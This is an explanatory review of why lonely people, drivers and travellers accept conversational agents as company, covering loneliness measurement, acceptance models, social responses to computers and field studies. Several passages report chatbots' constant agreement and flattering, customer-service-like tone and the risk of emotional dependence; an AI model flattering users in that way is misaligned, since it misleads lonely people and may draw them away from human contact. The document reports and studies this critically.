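# Companionship and Loneliness as Reasons for Accepting Conversational Agents, and the Risks of Relying on Them

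## Loneliness, conversational agents and how studies measure them

A conversational agent is software that holds a conversation with a person by text or voice. People use such agents to draft letters, look things up and set timers. Some people also talk to them for company, such as on a long drive, on a trip alone, or at home in the evening if they live alone. Companies sell some agents for this purpose, often as a remedy for loneliness. Researchers disagree about whether the remedy works, for whom, and what harm it might do.

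*I Actually Chatted with ChatGPT* (Guo, 2024) describes one such use in detail. In December 2023 Philip Guo, a professor who studies human-computer interaction, held several hour-long spoken conversations with the ChatGPT phone app while driving alone on California highways. When he was tired, music and podcasts did not keep him alert, but talking to someone in the car or on the phone did, and he wanted to know whether ChatGPT could take that person's place. On the way from Los Angeles to San Diego, the conversation moved from road trips to the San Diego Zoo, then to the menageries of ancient rulers, a *Star Trek* episode called "The Menagerie" and the business of television reruns. At moments he nearly forgot that he was talking to a machine, but then something would break the illusion. The app treated any long pause as the end of his turn, he could not interrupt it without touching the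 screen, and it sometimes mistook car noise for speech. Its tone reminded him of a customer service agent who agrees with whatever the caller says.

One question is why people accept a machine in a role that a friend on the phone normally fills, where acceptance means willingness to use a technology and keep using it. Another is whether the conversation helps, and with what. Guo wanted to stay awake and did not describe himself as lonely, so his satisfaction is weak evidence about loneliness. There are also possible risks. A driver's attention might drift from the road during an hour of conversation, and someone who uses an agent for a year might come to need it to steady their feelings, which is roughly what researchers mean by emotional dependence.

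### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. In *Measuring loneliness*, Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024) define it as the gap between the relationships people aspire to and the ones they have. The gap can open because friends move away or because a person starts to want more from their friends. An older definition by the psychologist Anne Peplau and her colleagues includes both the number and the quality of relationships. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* uses that definition for a survey in Japan.

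Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, whether or not one minds. An outsider can measure it by counting those contacts, but loneliness is a feeling that only the person concerned can report. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, cites a British study of about 4,500 people who were isolated, lonely or both. Only around 9 per cent were both, and most were lonely without an obvious shortage of contact.

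Solitude is time alone that a person has chosen, and Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) point out in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* that it can be restorative. They also distinguish between emotional loneliness (lacking a close attachment figure), social loneliness (lacking a wider network) and collective loneliness (lacking a group with which to share an identity). A single chat partner seems a more plausible substitute for a close attachment figure than for a network or a group.

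A person travelling alone may have any of these conditions. Someone who took the trip to get away from people has solitude. A long-haul driver who speaks to almost nobody from Monday to Friday is isolated that week, and may or may not mind. WIRED's *48 Hours in Tokyo With My AI Travel Companion* describes mild loneliness in someone with plenty of relationships. The writer's friends and family in New York were asleep during the Tokyo day. The writer felt "adrift" without their messages, and found it "strangely comforting" to open an app and read a cheerful greeting from David, an artificial travel companion. The loneliness probably lifted when the friends and family woke up.

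How an agent could help a traveller depends on whether the traveller is lonely, isolated or enjoying solitude. An agent might ease a lonely evening, but it can add human contact to an isolated person's week only by helping to arrange it, and someone enjoying solitude may not want to talk to one. The traveller may also have a better option. Gerald Bailey, a truck driver from Redding, California, told CalMatters (2026) that he deals with loneliness on the road by staying on the phone with his wife until she starts snoring. Some of his colleagues cannot do this because their employers forbid them to talk while driving and watch them through cameras in the cab. Such a rule would presumably also cover talking to a voice agent.

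### The UCLA Loneliness Scale

Researchers cannot observe loneliness directly, so they ask people about it. One of the most common questionnaires is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, from the University of California, Los Angeles. An earlier version consists of statements such as "I lack companionship". The psychologist Daniel Russell tested the current version in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996). This version has 20 questions that all begin "How often do you feel", and respondents answer never (1), rarely (2), sometimes (3) or always (4).

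SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* prints all 20 questions. For eleven of them, such as "How often do you feel left out?" and "How often do you ...", a more frequent answer indicates more loneliness. For the other nine, such as "How often do you feel part of a group of friends?", it indicates less, so the researcher reverses the scoring and "always" counts 1 and "never" counts 4. The scores add up to a total between 20 and 80, and higher totals mean more loneliness. Some researchers instead report the average score, which runs from 1 to 4, so a reader has to check which one a study used.

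The scale has no natural cutoff between lonely people and the rest. Gosling and colleagues describe a score above 43 as probably the most common threshold, but other researchers have used 39 or more, and 53 or more. A woman who answers "rarely" to all eleven lonely questions and "sometimes" to all nine reverse-scored ones gets 2 points for each answer, a total of 40. She counts as lonely only under the threshold of 39 or more. When Gosling and colleagues applied different thresholds to the same 1,742 French midwifery students, the share who counted as lonely varied greatly. Headlines about the percentage of lonely people therefore deserve more suspicion than comparisons of average scores.

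Large surveys often use a three-question version, which asks about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Scores usually range from 3 to 9, but the Japanese survey offered four answers per question, so its scores could range from 3 to 12. Scores on the short and long versions match fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 among the older adults whose results Carnegie Mellon University summarises and about 0.68 among the midwifery students (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none).

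Both forms measure general loneliness, meaning how lonely a person usually feels. Russell found that scores were fairly stable over a year, with a correlation of 0.73 between the first and second test. Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels right now, and it can change within minutes. Experimenters commonly ask people to rate it just before and just after a conversation. In experiments that Knowledge at Wharton reported, people rated their loneliness after 15 minutes with a chatbot. A drop in such a rating is real relief, but it doesn't show whether the person will be less lonely next month. A researcher who used only the 20 questions could miss that relief, because 15 minutes of pleasant talk can hardly change how often somebody feels shy or feels they have much in common with the people around them.

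Loneliness scores are also harder to interpret when the company is artificial. One of the questions is "How often do you feel that there are people you can turn to?" A devoted chatbot user might answer with the chatbot in mind. Their score would then improve without any change in their human relationships, and researchers could not tell this from the total.

### Companion apps, assistants and voice devices

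Companion apps are conversational agents that companies sell mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Replika lets users create a persona and reach it by text, call or voice note, and Character.AI lets them invent characters and talk to several at once. Roughly half a billion people have downloaded such apps, according to Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025). Studies define the term differently, which affects their results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) includes any app that provides "synthetic interaction partners". Ciriello and colleagues restrict the term to agents designed and used to simulate intimate relationships, so a study using their definition will tend to find more intense users.

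People also use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for company. In *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, de Wynter argues that this is more common than using dedicated companion apps, and riskier because nobody designed the assistants for lonely people.

Voice devices put an agent into a loudspeaker, a car or another object that people can talk to hands-free. This suits drivers and may suit some older people. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist who studies ageing, told Fortune (2025) that a voice chatbot does not require the dexterity of typing on a phone. The category overlaps with the other two, since Guo was using a general-purpose assistant by voice. Devices also do more than converse. Bennett describes a trial in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received an Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs Amazon's assistant Alexa. One man used his to video-call a niece he had not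 seen for a long time. Loneliness fell more among participants whose Echo had a screen, and calls like his may be part of the reason, so some of the benefit may have come from contact with other people rather than with Alexa.

### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the first famous conversational program, ELIZA, in 1966. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. In its best-known script, which imitated a psychotherapist, a remark about the user's mother prompted a question about the user's family. If no keyword matched, the program printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

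For decades most agents worked on similar principles with much larger scripts. The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, sorted each spoken request into one of many known types and gave a reply that staff had largely prepared. Replika, released in 2017, combined scripted dialogue with neural networks that picked or composed replies. Large language models then replaced most of the scripting. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, so they compose each new reply based on the conversation so far. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and models of this type now run in companion apps, phones and cars. For example, xAI's *How Tesla enables drivers to control the car with Grok Voice* (2026) describes an agent that Tesla drivers can talk to.

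Much of the older research tested quite different agents. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on agents that keep drivers alert. Many of these used a driving simulator and a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person does part of the machine's work. One such agent played pre-recorded messages every three minutes, so it could not have followed Guo's change of topic from zoos to *Star Trek*. Cockram and colleagues instead connected drivers to a live language model, GPT-4, but caution that later models may answer differently.

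The chatbot's instructions also matter. In the experiments that Knowledge at Wharton reported, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, while one instructed to be empathetic and upbeat had the largest effect. Voice has also improved since Guo's complaints in 2023. By July 2026, the reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I planned an entire weekend getaway using ChatGPT's voice mode* found talking easier than typing.

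So a scripted bot that failed to comfort anyone is poor evidence that current agents would fail, and one that nobody became attached to is poor evidence that current agents are safe. The secretary's request does suggest that some people will confide in a program they know is simple, and that this carries over to current agents.

### Study designs and effect sizes

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random. This spreads shy people, recently bereaved people and everyone else across the groups, so a later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would explain comes from the treatment. The comparison group matters because people often sign up for a study when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better anyway. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised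 trial with 981 people. The researchers assigned the form of the chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants largely chose how long to talk. The finding that heavier users were lonelier, which Fortune (2025) put at the top of its story, is therefore a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked more.

Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 active users of AI companions once each. A survey at one point in time can show which users feel closest to their companions, but it cannot show whether loneliness led to the closeness, the closeness led to loneliness, or something else, such as a divorce, caused both. Because this survey included only active users, it also leaves out everybody who tried an app and gave it up.

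Longitudinal studies question the same people repeatedly. Psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk, whose work appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year. Such data let researchers check whether a rise in chatbot use comes before or after a rise in loneliness. Researchers can also compare each person with their own earlier answers, which removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as shyness. Events during the study can still confound the results. A divorce, for example, may lead a person to use a chatbot in March and also leave them lonelier by June.

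Because studies use different questionnaires, researchers often convert results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by that spread:

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If UCLA totals have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points on the scale from 20 to 80. The statistician Jacob Cohen's common rule of thumb is that 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For comparison, single students in Gosling and colleagues' sample were lonelier than students in a relationship by 0.13 standard deviations on the long scale and 0.16 on the short one. If scores are bell-shaped, a difference of 0.13 means that the average single student is lonelier than about 55 per cent of the students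 with partners, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

Equal effect sizes can reflect different benefits. A 5-point difference gives a larger effect size in a group whose scores vary less, because it is divided by a smaller standard deviation. An improvement of half a standard deviation also means something different on a rating of loneliness "right now", taken ten minutes after a friendly chat, than on the UCLA scale after three months.

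## Theories of why lonely people accept a machine as company

Loneliness scores do not explain why people start using a conversational agent, so researchers have mostly drawn on older work for explanations. Studies of office software provided a general model of why people adopt a technology, and social psychology provided reasons why a lonely person might respond to a machine as company.

### The Technology Acceptance Model

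In the 1980s, the information systems researcher Fred Davis wanted to predict whether office workers would use a new computer program. He started from the theory of reasoned action, in which a person's intention to do something depends on how they feel about doing it and what they think people important to them would want. Davis at first dropped the part about other people and kept two beliefs about the program itself. According to *Technology Acceptance Model*, he defined perceived usefulness as the belief that a system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use as the belief that using it would be "free of effort".

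In the model, a worker tries a program and forms beliefs about how useful it is and how easy it is to use. Both beliefs can strengthen the intention to use the program, which leads to actual use. Ease may also work indirectly, because workers get more done with a program that takes less effort to operate and so see it as more useful.

To test the model, researchers write several statements for each belief, ask people to rate how much they agree with each one, for example on a five-point scale, and average the answers. They then calculate what share of the variance in intention, meaning how much people differ in their intention, the beliefs explain. The share can range from 0 per cent, where the beliefs don't help predict intention, to 100 per cent, where they predict everyone's intention exactly.

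Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, found that people's use of a program was more strongly correlated with how useful they thought it was than with how easy they found it. In his first study, the correlation with self-reported use was 0.63 for usefulness and 0.45 for ease. In the second, which asked people to predict their future use, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59. People seem to put up with an awkward program if it does something they need.

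Other researchers added further influences, and in 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and his colleagues merged eight rival models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It kept usefulness and ease of use under new names, brought back other people's opinions, and added practical conditions such as technical support. All these models concerned software at work. The older ones explained between 17 and 53 per cent of the variance in people's intention to use it, and UTAUT explained up to 70 per cent.

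### Why agents that talk needed a larger model

Heerink (2010), in *Assessing acceptance of assistive social robots by aging adults*, tested UTAUT by introducing older people in the Netherlands to the iCat, a cat-like tabletop robot with a movable face, and to Annie, a character on a screen. Each came in a more sociable and a less sociable version. UTAUT explained only 47 per cent of the variance in intention on average, and 34 per cent for the more sociable versions. People behaved differently towards a sociable agent, but questions about usefulness and effort did not measure the difference.

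Heerink therefore built a larger model, named after the Dutch city of Almere. It keeps usefulness and ease and adds several influences, three of which concern company:

- Perceived sociability is how capable of sociable behaviour the agent seems. One questionnaire statement is "I feel the robot understands me."
- Social presence is the feeling of dealing with a social being. One statement is "I can imagine the robot to be a living creature."
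- Perceived enjoyment is the pleasure of using the agent, whatever else it achieves. One statement is "I enjoy the robot talking to me."

An agent that seems sociable creates a stronger sense of presence, which makes the conversation more enjoyable, and enjoyment strengthens the intention to use the agent. Enjoyment can also make the agent seem easier to use. It belongs in this explanation because people often chat for the conversation itself, whereas they use a spreadsheet for the result.

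In *Enjoyment, intention to use and actual use of a conversational robot*, Heerink, Kröse and colleagues (2008) tested the last part of the chain. Thirty people aged 65 to 94 each spent about three minutes with an iCat that offered weather forecasts, television listings and jokes through a touch screen. After they filled in a questionnaire, the researchers left the robot in a tea room for several days and logged who used it. The more people had enjoyed the first session, the more they intended to use the robot, and those with stronger intentions did use it more. Twenty-three of the 30 came back, but the group averaged less than five minutes of use each over the whole period, far too little to count as company.

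The earlier links in the chain also have some support. In *Relating conversational expressiveness to social presence and acceptance* (2010), a study in an eldercare institution, people who felt more social presence had stronger intentions to use a robot. Across four experiments, Heerink's full model explained an average of 71 per cent of the variance in intention to use. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010), the journal article on the model, reports that the model explained 59 to 79 per cent of the variance in intention and 49 to 59 per cent of the variance in actual use.

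The figures for intention probably overstate how well the model explains it. Adding influences to a model nearly always raises the share of variance explained, some of the samples were small (one had 40 people), and participants rated their enjoyment and their intentions on the same questionnaire. Someone who had just taken a liking to the robot may have given high ratings throughout. The figures for actual use, which don't have this last problem, are lower.

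The Almere model does not include loneliness. *Why should I use social chatbots?* (Rüth, Eifler and Schneider, 2026) surveyed 180 potential users and explained about 75 per cent of the variance in their intention to use social chatbots with 14 personal characteristics. The most important were attitude towards such chatbots and experience with them. This finding leaves open where a favourable attitude comes from and why a lonely person might have one.

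### Social responses to computers

In *The Media Equation*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass (1996) argued that people treat computers socially without meaning to. If a colleague asks how you liked their talk, you will probably be kinder than if somebody else asks. Reeves and Nass found that people extended the same courtesy to computers. The general claim is called "Computers Are Social Actors", or CASA.

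*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the original 1994 experiment. A computer showed students 20 facts about American culture and gave them a 12-question test. It then told all of them that they had got the same eight questions right, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students rated the computer's performance either on that machine or on an identical one in another room. With ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Students were more polite to the computer that had taught them even though its program never called itself "I", used their names or mentioned emotions.

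Reeves and Nass attributed the result to evolution. They argued that the brain responds automatically to anything that sends social signals because, for almost all of human history, only living things, mostly other people, behaved socially. If so, experience with computers should not change the response. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the effects appeared even in people who denied that computers deserved social treatment.

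Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, using the original scripts, and the average was 5.7 in both groups. She thinks this is because a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in the early 1990s and no longer is. She also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume all computers share data through the cloud. The original result, from 20 students, may also have been partly luck.

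How much this matters for chatbots is unclear. A current agent says "I", remembers the user's name and asks about their day, which gives people much more to respond to than Heyselaar's desktop did. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) therefore treats desktop computers as a possible exception to a theory that otherwise still holds. But if novelty explains the old result, social responses to chatbots may fade too. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people rated a chatbot less likeable and less intimate with each conversation.

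Better evidence comes from studies that compare an agent directly with a person. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which the agent and the person performed equally well. People told agents as much about themselves as they told other people, and were about as willing to interact again. They found agents less likeable and less socially present, and treated them less generously. The evidence for equal responses was strong for self-disclosure but ambiguous for enjoyment, which is the link the Almere model most depends on. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so many used agents much simpler than today's.

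People also talk differently depending on whether they think their partner is a person or a machine. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had everyone converse by text with the same scripted program but told some of them that a person in the next room was typing. Those people did much more to build a relationship. Someone may therefore be happy to confide in an agent, and return the next evening, while making less effort with it than they would with a person.

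### Loneliness and anthropomorphism

Even if everyone responds socially to machines, lonely people may do so more, and *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) offers a reason. It names three causes of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict the thing in front of them, and when they lack connection with other people. In the theory's third case, they use something nearby as a substitute for human company.

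Epley and other colleagues tested the last cause in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). In the first study, people read about gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. Lonelier people were more likely to credit the gadgets with human qualities such as intentions. This was only a correlation, so the researchers then tried to make people feel lonely. They told some participants that a personality test predicted a lonely future, and these people reported more belief in God and other supernatural agents. In the third study, participants watched either a film clip meant to make them feel cut off from others, a frightening clip, or a neutral one. Those who watched the first clip were more likely to describe pets as considerate or sympathetic. The frightening clip did not have the same effect, so bad mood alone does not seem to explain the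 result.

The first study was small, but a replication with 178 people, led by Jennifer Bartz of McGill University, again found that lonelier people anthropomorphised more. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism* that the tendency weakened when people first thought about someone close to them. This is good evidence that the need for connection is a cause of anthropomorphism. Bartz also found that anxious attachment, a strong wish for closeness together with fear of abandonment, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. The people most drawn to an agent may therefore be those who worry about losing others, not necessarily those who are most isolated.

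Attributing a will to an alarm clock does not necessarily mean wanting its company. The experiments also used things with few human features, so participants had to imagine most of the human qualities themselves. A language model converses fluently with everyone, which might narrow the gap between lonely and other users. Human features may not affect acceptance much, though. In an experiment that followed the survey by Rüth and colleagues, a more human-like name and avatar only slightly raised people's intention to use a chatbot.

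### Television characters and other substitutes

Psychologists use the term "need to belong" for the drive to form and keep close relationships. Like hunger, it grows when nothing satisfies it, and some researchers think substitutes can partly relieve it. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called the one-sided relationships that viewers form with people on television "parasocial".

In *Social Surrogacy* (2009), Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg tested whether favourite television programmes satisfy the need to belong. People reported turning to these programmes when they felt lonely, and feeling less lonely while watching. In one experiment, the researchers aroused the need to belong in some participants and then asked them to describe a programme. These participants wrote more than others, but only when the programme was a favourite. In another experiment, thinking about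 a favourite programme protected people's mood and self-esteem after a reminder of trouble in a close relationship.

These experiments show that a substitute can help for a few minutes, but they were too short to show whether fans saw their friends less. Some related claims have failed to replicate. John Bargh and Idit Shalev reported in 2012 that lonely people make up for missing social warmth with warm baths and showers, but Brent Donnellan and colleagues found no reliable link in nine further studies with about 3,000 people.

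A conversational agent ought to be a stronger substitute than a television character because it answers. Eom and Renner (2026) make this point in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, after interviewing 20 people who use agents for company. A television character is the same for every viewer, while an agent replies to one user and builds up a shared history, which may leave the user feeling heard. One interviewee, recently divorced, dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but missed being known well by someone. Eom and Renner think CASA doesn't fully explain these relationships either, because it describes automatic reactions in brief encounters, and these users had deliberately kept a relationship going for months or years.

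### Two travellers with the same agent

Suppose Marta and Joel are each spending a week alone in Lisbon with the same voice agent on their phones. Marta has just separated from her husband and is lonely. Joel came for the quiet. Both think the agent suggests good restaurants, and both rate it 4 out of 5 for usefulness and for ease of use. The original Technology Acceptance Model uses only these two ratings, so it predicts that Marta and Joel will use the agent equally.

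For the extended model, suppose that enjoyment is the average of perceived sociability and social presence, and that intention depends on three things (the weights are invented):

intention = 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × ease + 0.5 × enjoyment

| | Marta | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of use | 4 | 4 |
| Perceived sociability | 4 | 3 |
| Social presence | 5 | 2 |
| Enjoyment | 4.5 | 2.5 |
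| Intention to use | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The agent behaves the same way towards both of them. Because Marta is lonely, she is more likely to sense that somebody is there, as Epley and colleagues would expect, so she enjoys the conversation more and is more likely to open the app tomorrow. If she calls her sister first, Bartz's result suggests the effect will weaken. When her sense of social presence drops to 3, her enjoyment falls to 3.5 and her intention to use the app falls to 3.75.

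Loneliness could also lead people to accept an agent by making it seem more useful. Davis tied usefulness to job performance, but Rüth and colleagues redefine it for social chatbots as help with entertainment and social interaction. On that definition, Marta might rate the agent's usefulness as 5, because company is one of the things she wants from it. Researchers who interviewed tourists have proposed that loneliness directly causes the intention to use an agent.

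### Displacement or support

The acceptance model predicts whether Marta will use the agent, but not whether she will be less lonely by Friday. There are two opposing hypotheses about how using it will affect her loneliness.

According to the displacement hypothesis, the agent replaces human company. Marta spends an hour with it instead of going down to the hotel bar. The agent may also ease her need to belong and so remove the discomfort that would have sent her there. Eom and Renner report that researchers also worry about an agent's constant agreement, which they fear gradually turns users' preferences away from the company of other people, who are less flattering and expect something in return.

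The support hypothesis holds that agents help people connect with others. Marta might use one to practise telling someone about the separation, or gain confidence from a conversation that goes well. Relief might also help by itself, since lonely people often expect rejection and an evening of feeling better could make her less guarded at breakfast. *A Solution or Usurper* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It acknowledges that prolonged use has been associated with greater loneliness, even when people used agents for practical tasks, but argues that an agent that adapts to the kind of relationship a user wants would reduce loneliness. The paper presents this as a theory and reports no test of it.

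The hypotheses lead to different predictions, depending on the kind of study:

| Study | If agents displace people | If agents support contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| Short experiment | Loneliness falls straight after the chat, and so does the wish to contact someone | Loneliness falls straight after the chat, and the wish to contact someone holds steady or grows |
| Trial lasting weeks | The agent group sees people less than the comparison group, and ends up as lonely or lonelier | The agent group sees people as much or more, and ends up less lonely |
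| Survey of existing users | Heavier users see people less and are lonelier than similar people who use agents less | Heavier users see people as much or more and are no lonelier than similar people who use agents less |

A short experiment that measures only loneliness cannot distinguish between the two theories, because both predict relief. The experimenter would also have to measure what people want to do next or, better, what they do. Trials are more informative, particularly if researchers follow up after people lose access to the agent. Practice and confidence should still help people then, whereas simple relief probably would not last.

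Surveys are the easiest to misread because research on anthropomorphism gives reason to expect lonely people among the heavy users from the start, so the comparison in the table is with similar people. What the agent replaces also matters. If Joel talks to it instead of watching television in his room, he loses no human contact, and neither hypothesis applies much to him.

Wei, Xie and Cheung (2026), in *The Relation between AI-Human Interaction and Human-Human Social Connectedness*, reviewed 29 studies of language models. Experiments linked talking to a model with feeling more connected to people, while one-off surveys found no clear link for general chatbots. The experimental result is some evidence against the idea that agents displace human contact, at least in the short run. The survey result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with strong displacement, because lonely people are more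 interested in agents, and that alone should have made users appear less connected. But Wei and colleagues could pool results from only eight studies, and people may feel more connected without seeing others more often.

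## Interviews and field trials with drivers, travellers and people living alone

Most theories about why people accept a machine as company grew out of research on office software, gadgets and television programmes. Some researchers have instead studied people who plausibly lack company, such as drivers on dull roads, tourists, and older people who live alone. They interviewed these people, or put an agent in their car or living room and asked them about the experience. This is a good way to learn why people like or dislike an agent, but few of the studies can show whether an agent makes anyone less lonely. A recent trial in Japan comes closest.

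### Drivers on a test track

Cockram and colleagues put 40 people, one at a time, in a converted Renault Zoe that drove itself around a closed track. The car had Level 3 automation, which means drivers may let go of the wheel but must be ready to take over when prompted. Having nothing to do makes people drowsy, so the researchers wanted to know whether a short chat would help. Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring systems, co-funded the study and employs two of its authors.

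Each drive lasted about 55 minutes. In the first half hour the drivers watched short documentaries and took over the controls three times. Then the videos stopped, and the car drove the same three-minute lap seven times. On the sixth lap a voice agent, also called Zoe, started a two-minute conversation with 25 of the drivers. The other 15 carried on in silence. Zoe asked the drivers what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The researchers had designed it to keep people alert and instructed it to have only short exchanges about the drive.

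The drivers rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9, with 9 the sleepiest. The average for all 40 rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 on the fifth lap. After the sixth lap, sleepiness had fallen in the group that talked to Zoe, while the silent group was significantly sleepier than before the drive. The groups differed significantly only at this last rating. Drivers gave it about a minute after the conversation ended, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

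Company may have had little to do with the effect. The 15 other drivers had nothing to occupy them on that lap, and a radio quiz might have woken them just as well. In an earlier experiment that Cockram and colleagues describe, Lukas Bier and his co-workers compared a human co-driver with a trivia game. Both delayed fatigue, and the game kept drivers more engaged as time went on. The test-track drivers also each had a safety driver beside them, whom the researchers had told them not to talk to. That is a strange social situation, and quite unlike Guo's solitary drive down a California highway.

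In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone said that Zoe was good at waking people up, but they disagreed much more about whether they would want it in their own car. Those in favour mentioned safety, games, a replacement for coffee, and companionship. The clearest remark about being alone came from a driver who thought an agent would be useful if you were "just travelling alone". This driver was in the silent group and heard Zoe only in a demonstration after the drive, so the remark was a guess about a hypothetical trip. The same driver also guessed that some people would have a lot of fun with Zoe.

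Accounts from drivers who had talked to Zoe on the track are better evidence. A 33-year-old woman said it felt good that "someone else is here to help me". A 31-year-old woman said it was like having somebody in the next seat, but that she wouldn't call it entertainment. After the two minutes were up, a few drivers tried to get Zoe talking again.

The researchers described three types of user, based on the interviews, videos and sleepiness ratings. Safety-first users want brief prompts about the road and otherwise to be left alone. Entertainment-seekers want music, games and novelty. Socially oriented users want warmth and a sense that somebody is with them. Many people showed features of more than one type, and some changed during the drive. The paper doesn't count the users of each type, so it can't be used to estimate the share of drivers who want company from their car.

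Several drivers rejected the agent. One man said the conversation had definitely made him more awake, but he found it "weird engaging with an LLM" (a large language model). He wondered how long anyone could keep up such superficial talk, and said a podcast or music was enough for him on long drives. A woman said the conversation made her more alert but was "really boring". Another driver would accept only two or three minutes of conversation every 20 minutes. Two people in the silent group worried that an agent would distract drivers, particularly if it asked them to look around.

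These answers are a problem for the original Technology Acceptance Model, which treats usefulness as the main reason people accept a technology. People agreed that Zoe was useful and still didn't want it. Cockram and colleagues explain this with a later version of the model, which also considers whether a system is relevant to what the person is trying to do. Questions about roadside wildlife aren't very relevant to somebody who wants company. One man wanted to talk about American politics but found that Zoe always brought the conversation back to the road. The researchers suggest letting drivers switch between a safety-only mode and a more sociable one.

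Other research on agents in cars has also focused on alertness. In one simulator study, drivers with a voice agent were 39 per cent more likely to take over the car successfully. In another, conversation with a language model increased electrical activity in the brain associated with alertness. Both results are good reasons to put an agent in a car, but neither measures loneliness. A lonely driver might well get more from an hour of talk than from two minutes about wildlife, but no trial seems to have tested this.

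### Tourists and travel chatbots

Studies of tourists have examined loneliness more directly, though with much weaker methods. In February and March 2021, researchers interviewed 15 people who had used a travel chatbot at least once in the previous two years. Their average age was 24, and most interviews took place online because of the pandemic. The chatbots came mainly from Chinese travel agencies, such as Ctrip, and from attractions. The Forbidden City in Beijing had one that let visitors talk to simulated Qing dynasty ministers, and the city's Longquan Temple had a robot monk that answered philosophical questions.

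All 15 participants said that lonely tourists tend to turn to these chatbots. They described loneliness from travelling alone, but also from feeling left out after an argument while travelling with family or friends. Most were reluctant to tell the people around them about it because they didn't want to spoil the mood. One said that complaining to a real person might affect that person badly, but that you needn't worry about this as much with a chatbot. Nine could imagine a chatbot as some kind of friend, and one compared such chats to keeping a diary.

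The finding that people want a listener they can't burden is probably the most durable, since it doesn't depend on how well the chatbot talks. If a traveller would have kept quiet anyway, talking to a chatbot doesn't replace any human contact. But a friend might have been glad to listen, and the traveller now has less reason to confide in one and find out.

Some of the same people disliked not knowing whether a person or a program was answering, and one was frightened when a chatbot replied better than expected. This is related to the "uncanny valley", the idea that things that seem almost human can be creepier than things that plainly aren't human. Others feared becoming addicted to a perfect virtual friend and losing their skill at dealing with real people, who are less predictable. Most of them worried about privacy, and one suspected that travel companies would use the conversations to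 charge loyal customers more.

The researchers drew up ten hypotheses from these interviews, three of which belong to the ordinary Technology Acceptance Model. The new ones propose that loneliness might affect acceptance directly and by two indirect routes. In the first, loneliness makes people see the chatbot as more human, which makes them keener to use it. In the second, seeing it as more human makes them more anxious, and anxiety makes the chatbot seem less useful and harder to use, and puts people off using it. A lonely tourist could therefore be more or less willing to use the chatbot than a contented one, depending on which route is stronger.

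The researchers had only 15 people's explanations of their own behaviour, which can't show whether the hypotheses are true. Testing the hypotheses would require measuring loneliness, anthropomorphism, anxiety and use in a much larger group, including people who had tried a travel chatbot and never gone back to it. The researchers called for quantitative work, but their conclusion also states that loneliness directly affects the intention to use a chatbot, as if they had shown it.

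The study is also dated. The agency chatbots answered basic questions and recommended itineraries, but interviewees complained that they failed on anything complicated. One interviewee enjoyed the childish replies because they were funny. A traveller in 2026 can talk aloud with a general-purpose assistant for an hour, so complaints about clumsy answers may no longer apply, and worries about addiction and lost social skills may be more relevant.

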